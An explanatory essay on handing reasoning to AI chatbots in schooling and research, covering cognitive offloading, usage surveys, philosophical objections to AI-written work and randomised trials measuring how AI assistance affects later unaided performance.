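# Handing Reasoning to AI in Education, Science and Shared Problem-Solving

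## Handing a thinking task to an AI system

People have long used tools to spare themselves mental work. They write things down instead of remembering them, and they use machines for long sums. Since the public launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, they can hand over reasoning too. People now use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to requests, for parts of the thinking in school essays, research papers and teamwork. Whether they think better with this help or just think less depends on which parts they hand over and what they do with the rest.

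A student writes a 500-word essay alone on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. She finds and reads sources, then narrows the topic to a question she can answer at that length, such as whether the charge would fall mainly on low-paid commuters. She works out an argument by deciding what the evidence supports and what an opponent would reply. Then she drafts the text and checks the figures, the quotations and whether her conclusion follows.

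| Step | Notebook | Calculator | Search engine | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Stores references | No help | Lists pages for her to read | Finds, reads and summarises |
| Framing a question | Stores ideas | No help | Turns up questions others have asked | Proposes a question and narrows it |
| Arguing | Stores an outline | Works out percentages | Turns up others' arguments | Builds an argument, with objections and replies |
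| Drafting | Stores the draft | No help | No help | Writes the 500 words |
| Checking | Stores the original figures | Repeats the sums | Confirms single facts | Criticises and corrects the draft, sometimes wrongly |

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. The older tools leave most of the essay to the student. With a calculator, she still has to decide that a percentage is worth working out, choose the two numbers, and explain what the result means for her argument. A reasoning model can do these things too, and she can hand over all five steps in a single request.

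### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding by changing how much information a person has to process (Risko and Gilbert, 2016, *Cognitive Offloading*). Risko and Gilbert's examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. A University of Waterloo profile of Risko, *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think*, adds pen and paper, hand gestures and the internet.

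Typing a request to a chatbot fits the definition too, but it can save far more work. Tilting the head saves the viewer from turning the picture in her mind, but she still has to recognise what it shows. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, a report on schools for the University of Technology Sydney, say the new development is that people can offload analysis, synthesis and creation. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes that earlier technologies automated simpler mental work, and schools adapted by teaching the harder kinds that machines could not do. Learners can now hand over much of that harder work as well, which leaves schools less room to adapt in the same way.

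A model's argument is also harder to check than a notebook entry or a calculator's answer. The student knows what is in her notebook because she wrote it, and a working calculator gives the right sum, but a model's argument comes in fluent, confident prose whether or not it is sound. To judge it, she needs knowledge of the subject, which is often what writing the essay was meant to teach her.

### Performance with the AI and without it

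Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person later does a comparable task without it. An essay written with a chatbot shows only assisted performance. Fan writes *K*₀ for what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use and *K*₁ for what she can do unaided afterwards, including after a delay and on new problems. Learning is the change, Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, which the quality of the work produced in between doesn't measure.

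An invented example shows how the two can diverge. A teacher splits sixty students into two classes by drawing lots. For eight weeks, one class practises with a chatbot and the other without. Both classes take a test without AI before and after this period. The table gives average marks out of 100.

| Class | First test, no AI | Practice work | Final test, no AI | Δ*K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With chatbot | 60 | 80 (assisted) | 56 | −4 |
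| Without chatbot | 60 | 68 | 64 | +4 |

The chatbot class is 12 marks ahead on the practice work but 8 marks behind on the final test. Its test score is also below its own starting point, which can happen when students forget what they have stopped practising. Fan cites a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in which AI access likewise raised practice scores and lowered later exam scores, compared with those of students without it.

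Drawing lots makes the example a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance. The groups therefore differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the condition. To compare results across tests with different marking scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If the final test has an SD of 16 marks, the effect of the chatbot is (56 − 64) / 16 = −0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average student from the chatbot class would score at about the 31st percentile of the other class.

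### Asking for the answer or for an explanation

In delegating use, a student asks a chatbot for the finished answer or text, with a prompt such as "Write 500 words on congestion charging." In explanatory use, she does the task herself and asks the same chatbot for explanations, hints or criticism, for example by pasting in her draft and asking which paragraph is weakest. Some studies call delegating use automation or outsourcing, and some call explanatory use augmentation.

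A product's design pushes people towards one or the other but doesn't determine which they do. Fan therefore separates the condition a system sets, such as a chatbot that gives only hints, from the share of the thinking the person does. A student can click through a series of hints without considering any of them, or get a complete answer and test every line. Use can also vary within a single essay. The student might frame the question and build the argument herself, delegate the first draft, and then check it carefully. So Fan treats the division of work as a profile across planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting. Most surveys and usage data are much less detailed.

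### Why effort helps people learn

Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. Lodge and Loble count self-testing, its most familiar form, among the few study habits that help across subjects. They also describe a 2025 classroom study by Duplice in which students who had to produce a word from a cue remembered more vocabulary in the long run than students who only reviewed the words. Psychologists call this the generation effect. When a chatbot supplies the word, or the paragraph, the student is reviewing it instead of producing it.

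Retrieving information from memory and noticing and correcting one's own errors are two of several "desirable difficulties", a term from the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork for conditions that make practice feel harder and learning last longer. Students have trouble seeing the benefit because smooth practice feels like progress. Lodge and Loble warn that fluent AI text strengthens this illusion of competence, because students who find an explanation easy to read believe they could have given it themselves.

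Difficulty helps people learn only up to a point, because working memory, which holds what they are thinking about, has room for perhaps four new items at a time. Learning consists of building organised knowledge in long-term memory, which has no practical limit, but a task that overloads working memory teaches little. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students in which novices who received only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them, while direct feedback led to more revision.

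Lodge and Loble's main distinction is between beneficial and detrimental offloading. Every learning task has an intrinsic load, which is the difficulty of the material itself, and an extraneous load, which comes from confusing instructions, awkward layout or side tasks. Offloading is beneficial when it removes extraneous load, leaving more attention for the material, and detrimental when it removes the intrinsic work. On their account, a student who has the AI check the grammar of her history essay can give more attention to weighing evidence. If she asks it for the whole essay, she does no retrieval or analysis and builds no lasting knowledge.

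They cite a 2025 study of 240 students by Hong and colleagues as evidence for the beneficial kind of delegation. Students who learned to delegate brainstorming and grammar, and to spend their own effort on analysis and evaluation, improved more in critical thinking than the comparison groups. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning it did not assign students to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

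Its list of tasks to delegate also shows how hard it is to separate side tasks from what a course is meant to teach. Brainstorming may be a side task in one course and the main thing to learn in another, and grammar is plainly part of what a language class teaches. The person's level of skill matters too. Fan distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people still forming the skill, and stresses that the same person can be in both positions, like an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar library. Delegating a first draft carries less risk of this sort for a historian with thirty published papers than for a first-year student.

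Lodge and Loble suggest that studies reporting benefits from AI have mostly measured assisted or short-lived performance. This claim is too sweeping, because Fan cites a trial of 211 supervised participants in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later.

Hardman's *The "Cognitive Offloading" Paradox* reports a 2026 survey in which Wang and Zhang questioned 912 students in China, Europe and the United States in three waves, two weeks apart. Students who offloaded more reported more change in how they understood their subjects, though the researchers had expected offloading to go with shallower learning. Students who examined AI output more critically also reported more change. Hardman concludes that learners should offload substantially or not at all, because a follow-up analysis found the least benefit at moderate levels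 of offloading. The survey cannot support that advice, because it relied on students' own accounts of their learning and did not assign anyone to offload more or less. Students who were already reflective may both delegate with more purpose and describe their learning in deeper terms. The survey does provide some evidence against the assumption that people who delegate a lot must be uncritical.

### How many students and researchers use AI

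Almost all students in rich countries use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. It found that 95% used AI in some way, and 94% had used it to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The most common use was asking for an explanation of a concept, which 61% had done. A quarter had edited AI-generated text into assessed work, and 12% had included such text directly, up from 3% in 2024.

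American students describe themselves in much the same way. The *Dartmouth AI Survey 2026*, a weighted national sample of 1,003 college students in September 2026, found that 61% used AI to explain difficult concepts, 11% used it to find answers to problem sets and 8% pasted in its text with little editing. About half thought their peers did each of the last two things. Either students are too suspicious of one another or they under-report their own delegating, and the survey can't establish which. Usage records suggest more delegation than the self-reports do. Fan cites Anthropic's classification of 574,740 student conversations, published in 2025, which found that in about 47% the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further exchange. But the survey counts students, while the usage records count conversations. A student who asks for one explanation and twenty answers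 appears in a survey as someone who uses AI for explanations.

Many schoolchildren also use AI for schoolwork. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) describes a poll of 1,200 people aged 12 to 19, in which three quarters of the AI users had used it for homework or learning. In the 2025 round of PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, the OECD found that 46% of students in its member countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. About one in five used AI for schoolwork almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

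PISA also shows why randomised experiments matter. Students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising and drafting scored about 20 points higher in science than students who did, a gap that the OECD equates with roughly a year of schooling. Students who used AI weekly for general purposes scored about the same as non-users. PISA did not assign students to use AI, so the gap could mean that delegating schoolwork holds students back, or that students who already struggle delegate more of it.

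Researchers have taken up AI almost as widely. In a Higher School of Economics survey of about 1,200 scientists in Russia, 85% used AI (Российская газета, *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе*, 2026). *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, conducted for Google, in which nearly half used AI every day. Respondents reported saving almost seven hours a week, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a heavy need to check AI output.

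OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. According to OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* page, 68% of the scientists developed research ideas with ChatGPT. When looking for a direction, scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, which is delegating use. For a specific research question, they typically brought the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. They did not necessarily accept the other answers unread, because the messages don't show checking done outside the chat.

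These scientists had signed up for the plan, so they were already interested in AI. Software rather than people sorted their messages into categories. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许悦, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds results from the 251 participants whom OpenAI questioned directly. They estimated that they finished research tasks almost twice as fast with ChatGPT, and about 45% said they later spent time checking or correcting its answers.

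## Why it can matter who did the thinking

A philosophy student believes that people deserve blame for forgetting things, even though nobody chooses to forget. She reasons that someone who forgets a friend's operation shows how little the friend matters to him. She types these two sentences into a chatbot and gets back a 1,500-word essay. The essay distinguishes blame from regret, raises the objection that exhausted parents forget things they care about deeply, and answers it. She reads the essay, agrees with it and hands it in unchanged.

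People might object to a student handing in an essay written by a chatbot for four separate reasons. First, she missed the practice of writing it. Second, her teacher can't tell from it what she can do. Third, she may not understand the argument, and she didn't work it out herself. Fourth, readers assume that an essay's author stands behind what it asserts, and she may be unable to. Supposing that the chatbot's output were flawless can help show what each objection rests on.

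### Doing the work builds skill

Had the student written the essay herself, she would also have become slightly better at writing the next one. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, models this ability, which he calls judgment, as a stock that shrinks without use:

*J*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*J*ₜ + *L*(*g*, *r*, *v*, *f*; *J*ₜ)

Here *J*ₜ is the author's judgment now, δ is the rate at which it decays, and *L* is what she gains from four activities: putting a vague idea into explicit words (*g*), revising (*r*), verifying against sources (*v*) and getting feedback (*f*). Fourie distinguishes delegating the sentences from delegating the first attempt to put the problem into words. Delegating the first attempt reduces *g*, but delegating the sentences need not if the author has already worked out what she wants to say. The student delegated most of both, because she had a claim and a reason but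 no account of what blame is or what objections she might face.

Fourie cites a meta-analysis that pooled 56 school experiments. Pupils who wrote about what they were studying in mathematics, science or social studies learned more, with an average gain of roughly 0.30 SD, though effects varied widely. The experiments don't separate the four activities, so Fourie's list is an assumption rather than an estimate. The lost practice also matters more to some people and institutions than to others. A journal editor can care only about the text, but a university that teaches first-year students should put a high value on their later judgment.

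If the chatbot never made a mistake, the student would not need the skill to catch its errors, and she might not need it at all. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo imagines AI with every skill that humans have, and warns against preparing a generation for skills it will not end up needing. The warning is reasonable for skills that are only a means to a product, such as extracting square roots by hand. It is weaker for philosophical argument, which people also use to decide what they believe. Even if a chatbot can write a good essay on either side, the student still has to decide which side she agrees with.

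### Work as evidence of ability

Teachers set essays partly to find out what students can do. This worked because students who couldn't argue had trouble producing a well-argued essay. Economists call such an essay a signal, meaning that it is informative because only some people can produce it with reasonable effort.

Fourie reports experiments by Cowgill and colleagues on hiring and start-up investment. When applicants had access to ChatGPT, evaluators became 4 to 9% less accurate at telling stronger applicants from weaker ones. But accuracy rose for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, because clumsy English had been hiding how good they were. So AI prose removes information only when the quality of the writing would have helped evaluators judge what they wanted to know.

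Better AI makes this problem worse, since a teacher can't rank thirty flawless essays. But she can ask a student why an exhausted parent isn't to blame, then change the case to a doctor who forgets a patient's allergy. Ten minutes of answers may show more of what the student understands than the essay would have, and for that purpose it no longer matters who wrote the essay.

### Understanding and achievement by proxy

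A person can pay someone to mow her lawn, but not to understand blame for her. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI may take away all of learners' "epistemic credit", the credit for having worked something out. They see less danger in explanatory use, such as getting feedback on one's own attempt.

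People come to understand arguments by reading them, so the student could study the chatbot's essay until she understood it. Mohamed Mannaa, a plant pathologist at Cairo University, writes in *When Thinking Is Outsourced* (2026) that someone who can't explain the central argument without looking at the AI's output doesn't own the work. The student might pass this test after an evening's study, but coming up with the reply to the objection about parents would still not be her achievement. Similarly, someone who copies a crossword's printed solution has a correct grid but hasn't solved the crossword.

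This objection applies only where somebody wants to understand the result or to have achieved it themselves. Nobody cares who worded a fire-safety notice, but mathematicians care who proved a theorem, because a machine's proof can establish that the theorem is true while leaving them unable to see why.

### Standing behind a text

Philosophers of language such as J. L. Austin and John Searle argued that saying something is often a way of doing something, such as making a promise. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, applies this idea to machine text. In one example, a judge reads a beautifully written letter of remorse. If a chatbot wrote it, improving the letter wouldn't help, because the judge wants to know whether the defendant is sorry. Readers can also challenge a human author and hold her responsible. With machine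 text, Srivastava argues, responsibility spreads among the person who typed the prompt, the people who trained the model and those who created its data.

Srivastava accepts ghostwriting because a ghostwritten text still came from a coherent human mind. This puts too much weight on where the words came from. A tenant promises to pay the rent by signing the lease, whoever drafted it. Similarly, a student asserts what her essay says by reading it, agreeing with it and putting her name on it. It is harder to tell whether she can defend it if her teacher asks, for example, how blame differs from regret.

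*Delegated Reasoning and Epistemic Accountability in Human–Machine Cognition* (2026) also emphasizes what the author does with the words. It compares a researcher who uses a language model to a principal investigator, the senior scientist who directs a laboratory and answers for the work of its junior members. On this view, the ethical distinction is between responsible and negligent delegation, and a researcher delegates responsibly if she has verified what she publishes. The paper scores a statement +1 if it is sound and a person has checked it and taken responsibility for it, 0 if nobody has verified it, and −1 if it is false or harmful. A true statement from a flawless model therefore scores 0 until someone verifies it. Authors who skip verification leave the work to unpaid reviewers, so the paper asks authors to put more effort into it than they expect from reviewers.

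This standard is right about accountability, but it doesn't cover the other objections. Principal investigators have usually learned to do the work they delegate. If the student checked every step of her essay, she would have delegated responsibly, but she would still have missed the practice and given her teacher a misleading picture of her ability. The paper also treats verification as yes-or-no, when an author can do anything from skimming an argument to reconstructing it. The laboratory comparison also raises a problem about credit, because junior scientists who work out results normally expect to share the authorship.

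A text may also fail to be authentic, meaning that it doesn't express what its author thinks in a way that is recognisably hers. Fourie grants that readers can reasonably value authenticity separately from a text's quality. *Thinking About Thinking With Machines That Think* argues that unless the writer steers a model, its output drifts towards the most typical position in its training data, and that scholars who accept this output miss the chance to find out where they differ from the consensus. In a trial course, seven neuroscience PhD students recorded their intentions before writing essays with AI. The researchers compared the essays with the model's best output from the same starting material and found differences that they attribute to the students' own judgment. A trial with seven volunteers can show that this is possible, but it is too small to establish how common it is.

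Even the student's thesis may not stay entirely her own. Fourie describes an experiment with 2,582 participants, some of whom wrote about a public question with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The views of those who used the assistant ended up about 0.4 points closer to that side, on a five-point scale, than the views of people who wrote unaided. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between creating something intentionally oneself and extending one's thinking into an outside process.

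### The extended mind

All four objections assume that the student and the chatbot are separate, and that the chatbot did the student's thinking. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count when it happens outside. They discuss players of the computer game Tetris, who often rotate a falling shape with a button to find out whether it fits. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while picturing the rotation takes about 1,000.

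Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. They list four features that make the case clear: Otto consults the notebook constantly, can get at it easily, automatically accepts what he finds there, and consciously accepted it at some earlier time. They are unsure whether the last is necessary.

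For many students, a chatbot on a phone has the first two features, but the third is a problem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that people should not automatically accept what a language model produces, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". This objection disappears if the output is flawless, so flawless AI strengthens the case that the chatbot is part of the student's mind, and therefore that she didn't think by proxy.

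There are other reasons for doubt. The student had never considered the reply about exhausted parents, let alone accepted it, before the chatbot produced it. The chatbot would also have written much the same essay for anyone who typed the same two sentences, whereas Otto's notebook records his own life. And critics of the thesis have long argued that something can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it.

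Clark, a founder of the extended mind thesis, applied it to generative AI in a 2025 article. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, but called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep delegation from degrading a person's own thinking. So even he thinks it matters which processes people hand over.

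The thesis does mean that teachers have to justify taking AI away from students. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, much as removing part of the brain would. If they are right, an exam without AI tests a student with part of her mind missing. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system people reason with needs a justification even if the system only supports their thinking from outside. Teachers often have one, because the student will sometimes have to argue without the chatbot or decide whether to believe it.

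### Calculators and second languages

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus predicts that writing will weaken people's memory and make them seem wise without being wise. Fourie notes that this warning survives because Plato wrote it down. People had similar fears about calculators, but Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

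Mannaa replies that earlier tools replaced manual effort, not cognitive effort. A commenter on his post objected that slide rules and calculators took over the thinking in multiplication, and the commenter is right. A better distinction is that generative AI can also compose the argument. Margondai and colleagues describe the idea that this makes AI more harmful as a hypothesis with early and limited support. The history of earlier tools shows that people can give up one kind of thinking and get better at another, but not whether they can safely give up composing arguments.

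For people who write in a second language, the benefit is more immediate. Fourie cites a survey of researchers in eight countries. Among those who had published only one paper in English, researchers from countries with lower English proficiency were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to report that a paper had been rejected because of their language. He also cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three sites. After they apparently began using AI, scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions posted about 89% more papers a month on two of the sites. The increase was between 24% and 46% for scholars in English-speaking countries whose names were classed as Caucasian.

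These figures are shaky because the researchers inferred AI use from word patterns, and many such detectors mistake second-language writing for AI writing. They also dated each author's adoption to the first month with a flagged paper, which can produce an apparent gain where there is none. But the survey of rejections is enough to show that writing in a second language puts researchers at a disadvantage.

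Suppose a classmate of the philosophy student works out her argument in Spanish, including an objection and her reply, and has the chatbot translate it into English. She has practised arguing, understands the result and can defend it. The essay no longer shows how well she writes English, which matters in a language course but hardly matters in a philosophy course.

### Is writing thinking?

The classmate's case holds only if she could finish thinking before the English prose was written. Mannaa, like many teachers of writing, holds that writing is one of the main ways people work out what they think. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that writers discover the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often find a flaw in its foundations along the way. The philosophy student might have written that forgetting shows how little a friend matters, then remembered her own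 exhausted mother as she began the next sentence. The chatbot gave her the objection together with an answer to it, so she never had to wonder whether her thesis was false.

Fourie replies that "writing" covers at least seven tasks, including putting settled content into grammatical sentences, making a vague idea explicit, criticising a draft and choosing what to emphasise. Authors can often delegate the sentences, but they form their judgment by making the idea explicit. Faster drafting also lets authors test more versions of an argument. In his illustration, an author with forty hours, who needs seven to draft each version and one to check it, can test five. If AI cuts the drafting to one hour, she can test twenty, though she must still check them all herself.

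He concedes that he can't fully answer McCloskey. His arithmetic works only if easier drafting leaves the author's ability to judge a draft unchanged, and McCloskey doubts that it does, above all for original arguments. This objection doesn't apply to the classmate, who wrote her argument out in full in Spanish, but it does apply to an author who gives the AI only notes.

Fourie proposes that a writer first record her question, main claim, evidence and doubts in her own rough words, then use AI for help with language and criticism, and finally verify the result independently. The order matters because if a fluent draft comes first, she judges every alternative against it. Mannaa has a similar rule for trainees, who should write the first version with their own brains and use tools only for polishing. Fourie would accept a page of rough notes that included the student's own attempt at an objection,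 but Mannaa would want the whole essay in the student's own words.

Neither rule has much direct evidence behind it. Fourie reports a persuasion experiment in which reasoning privately beforehand gave people only slight, statistically insignificant protection, and he notes that true beginners often learn more from worked examples than from unguided attempts. He also discloses that he used Claude and OpenAI's Codex for drafting, revision and other tasks, and calls his disclosure "a promise, not a proof". He suggests giving some authors a generated draft first and others help only after their own attempt, then testing both groups without AI. If writing one's own account first gives no protection, he says, authors should drop the rule.

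## What experiments show about learning with an AI assistant

Since 2023, researchers have run randomised experiments to test whether people learn more or less when they practise with an AI assistant. In several of these, people who had used a chatbot did worse on a later test without it. In one careful experiment, chatbot users did better, perhaps because of how it differed from the others.

### High-school mathematics with GPT-4

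*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, pupils from about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics. A control group solved practice problems with textbooks and class notes. Another group had laptops with GPT Base, a plain chat program running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions.

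During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, where nobody could use AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils with GPT Base had used it as a "crutch".

These percentages compare each group's average with the control group's, so a 17% loss doesn't mean 17 marks out of 100. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the loss at 0.19 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average pupil from the GPT Base group would score at about the 42nd percentile of the control group. That is a real loss for a few hours of practice, but smaller than a reader might assume from the 17% figure.

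The two chat programs can be compared directly because both used GPT-4 and assignment was random. Getting hints instead of solutions raised exam scores by 0.18 SD, which almost exactly cancels the loss. So the harm came from something only GPT Base allowed, most plausibly taking solutions without working them out. But the GPT Tutor pupils learned no more than pupils with a textbook, even though they more than doubled the control group's practice scores. A school that judged either program by practice scores would have badly overrated it.

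### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

Much of the earlier experimental evidence came from small studies, such as one that recorded EEG from essay writers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform and ran three experiments of about 15 minutes each.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, which rose in difficulty from 5/6 − 1/3 to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with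 73% for the control group, a difference of 0.42 SD. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11% for the control group. The researchers treat skipping as a measure of giving up, since wrong answers carried no penalty.

But the first experiment excluded people in a way that made its two groups hard to compare. It dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, in order to remove participants who couldn't do basic fractions. This worked in the control group, but people in the AI group who were just as bad at fractions could stay in by copying three answers from the assistant. Together with a check for inattentive participants, the rule removed 41 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If all of those people would have failed every test problem, putting them back would bring both groups' scores to about 55% and erase the difference.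 That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the first experiment can't establish much by itself.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them. The AI could no longer help anyone avoid exclusion, and the two groups lost similar shares of people, 11.7% and 12.9%. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and then disappeared, in case losing a sidebar was itself distracting. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. This difference of 0.19 SD is less than half that in the first experiment, though chance alone would seldom produce it. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

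The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner comes mainly from this experiment, which had 168 participants after exclusions and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The evidence for lower scores is stronger because they appeared in both of the experiments with sound exclusions.

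These lower scores may be due more to reduced effort than to reduced learning. Most adults have seen fractions before, the test came minutes after the practice, and nobody was paid more for correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. A 15-minute experiment can't show whether this effect would wear off by the next day or build up with daily use. A better model would probably not have changed the results, since GPT-5 already had the correct solutions.

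### A programming library and a surprise test

Programmers often have to learn new tools while working, and an assistant can write the code before they have learned anything. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by having engineers use Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. Anthropic, the AI company that published the research, describes the participants as 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, and the rest had only web search and documentation. After coding two features, all participants took a quiz.

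The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to catch an assistant's mistakes. The AI group finished in a median of about 19.5 minutes and the others in about 23, but this difference could be due to chance. The engineers who delegated all the coding to the AI did work somewhat faster, but they learned less about the library.

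Each group had 26 people, so the data are compatible with a loss anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. In the three that preserved learning, people asked follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked about concepts while writing the code themselves. The patterns averaged about four people each, so these results are more useful for suggesting ideas than for measuring effects.

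A learning loss seen right after practice might disappear or grow over the following weeks. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) studied 120 business students at the Brazilian university where he teaches, and waited 45 days before testing them. The students had two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) however they liked, and the other half were told to use only notes, textbooks, libraries and ordinary web search. On the surprise test, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of questions correctly and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

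Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though the two groups lost similar numbers. Barcaui did not check whether the students told not to use ChatGPT avoided it. If some of them used it secretly, the groups differed less than intended, and the measured difference is probably too small. He argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he gave no test straight after the presentations, so they may instead have learned less to begin with.

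Another explanation is that the students with ChatGPT studied less. By their own estimates, they spent 3.2 hours on the task, while the other students spent 5.8 hours. When Barcaui adjusts for study time, the gap shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.65 on a ten-point scale. The adjusted gap is weaker evidence than the original one because study time was not randomly assigned.

### A trial in which AI access helped

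Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect in a trial at Middlebury College in spring 2025. They brought 211 undergraduates into computer labs for what they had advertised only as "a study on learning". Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The researchers randomly chose which labs allowed AI. Students in those labs had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open in a browser tab and could use it as they wished. Students in all the labs could read an introductory text and search the web. Proctors watched every lab, and almost nobody used AI where it wasn't allowed.

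After the essay, everyone answered five multiple-choice questions without help. Students without AI access got 56.3% right, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher. About a week later, 205 of the students came back for a ten-question test and another essay, again without help. They had not known they would be tested again, and only 5% had looked anything up in between. Students who had not had AI access got 50.0% of the questions right, and the AI group scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) higher. Human graders, who didn't know which group each student was in, and an AI grader rated the AI group's later essays 0.24 SD higher.

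These are large effects for half an hour's study. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education, in which the median effect on test scores was 0.10 SD. Their own figures also average in the roughly 30% of the AI group who could have used AI but didn't. Their estimate of the immediate gain for students who did use it is 0.41 SD.

The lasting gain is less certain than the immediate one. If AI access had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the later test about 7% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold. The July 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes's paper reported a stronger result, with 5.1 of an initial 6.7 points remaining after a week, or about three quarters. In the October version, 3.9 of 7.2 points remain, or just over half. However, the October version reports a clearer improvement in overall essay quality.

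Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students from the AI labs were more likely to break the rules during the first test, by 5.6 percentage points according to the proctors and 9.6 according to the students. The gain falls to 0.24 SD without the students whom proctors caught, and to 0.15 SD without those who confessed. Nobody broke the rules in the later test, so cheating can't explain the smaller gain there.

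Students with AI access learned more than students without it, but did not rate their own knowledge any higher. This is some evidence against the worry that fluent AI text makes people think they know more than they do. The students who had worked without AI overestimated its benefit, guessing that it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

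| Trial | Learners | Model | Task | Effect of AI access on unassisted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils | GPT-4 | Mathematics practice | −0.19 SD with plain chat, about 0 with hints |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults after exclusions | GPT-5 | Fractions | −0.19 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults after exclusions | GPT-5 | Reading questions | −0.42 SD |
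| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | GPT-4o | Coding with a new library | −0.74 SD |
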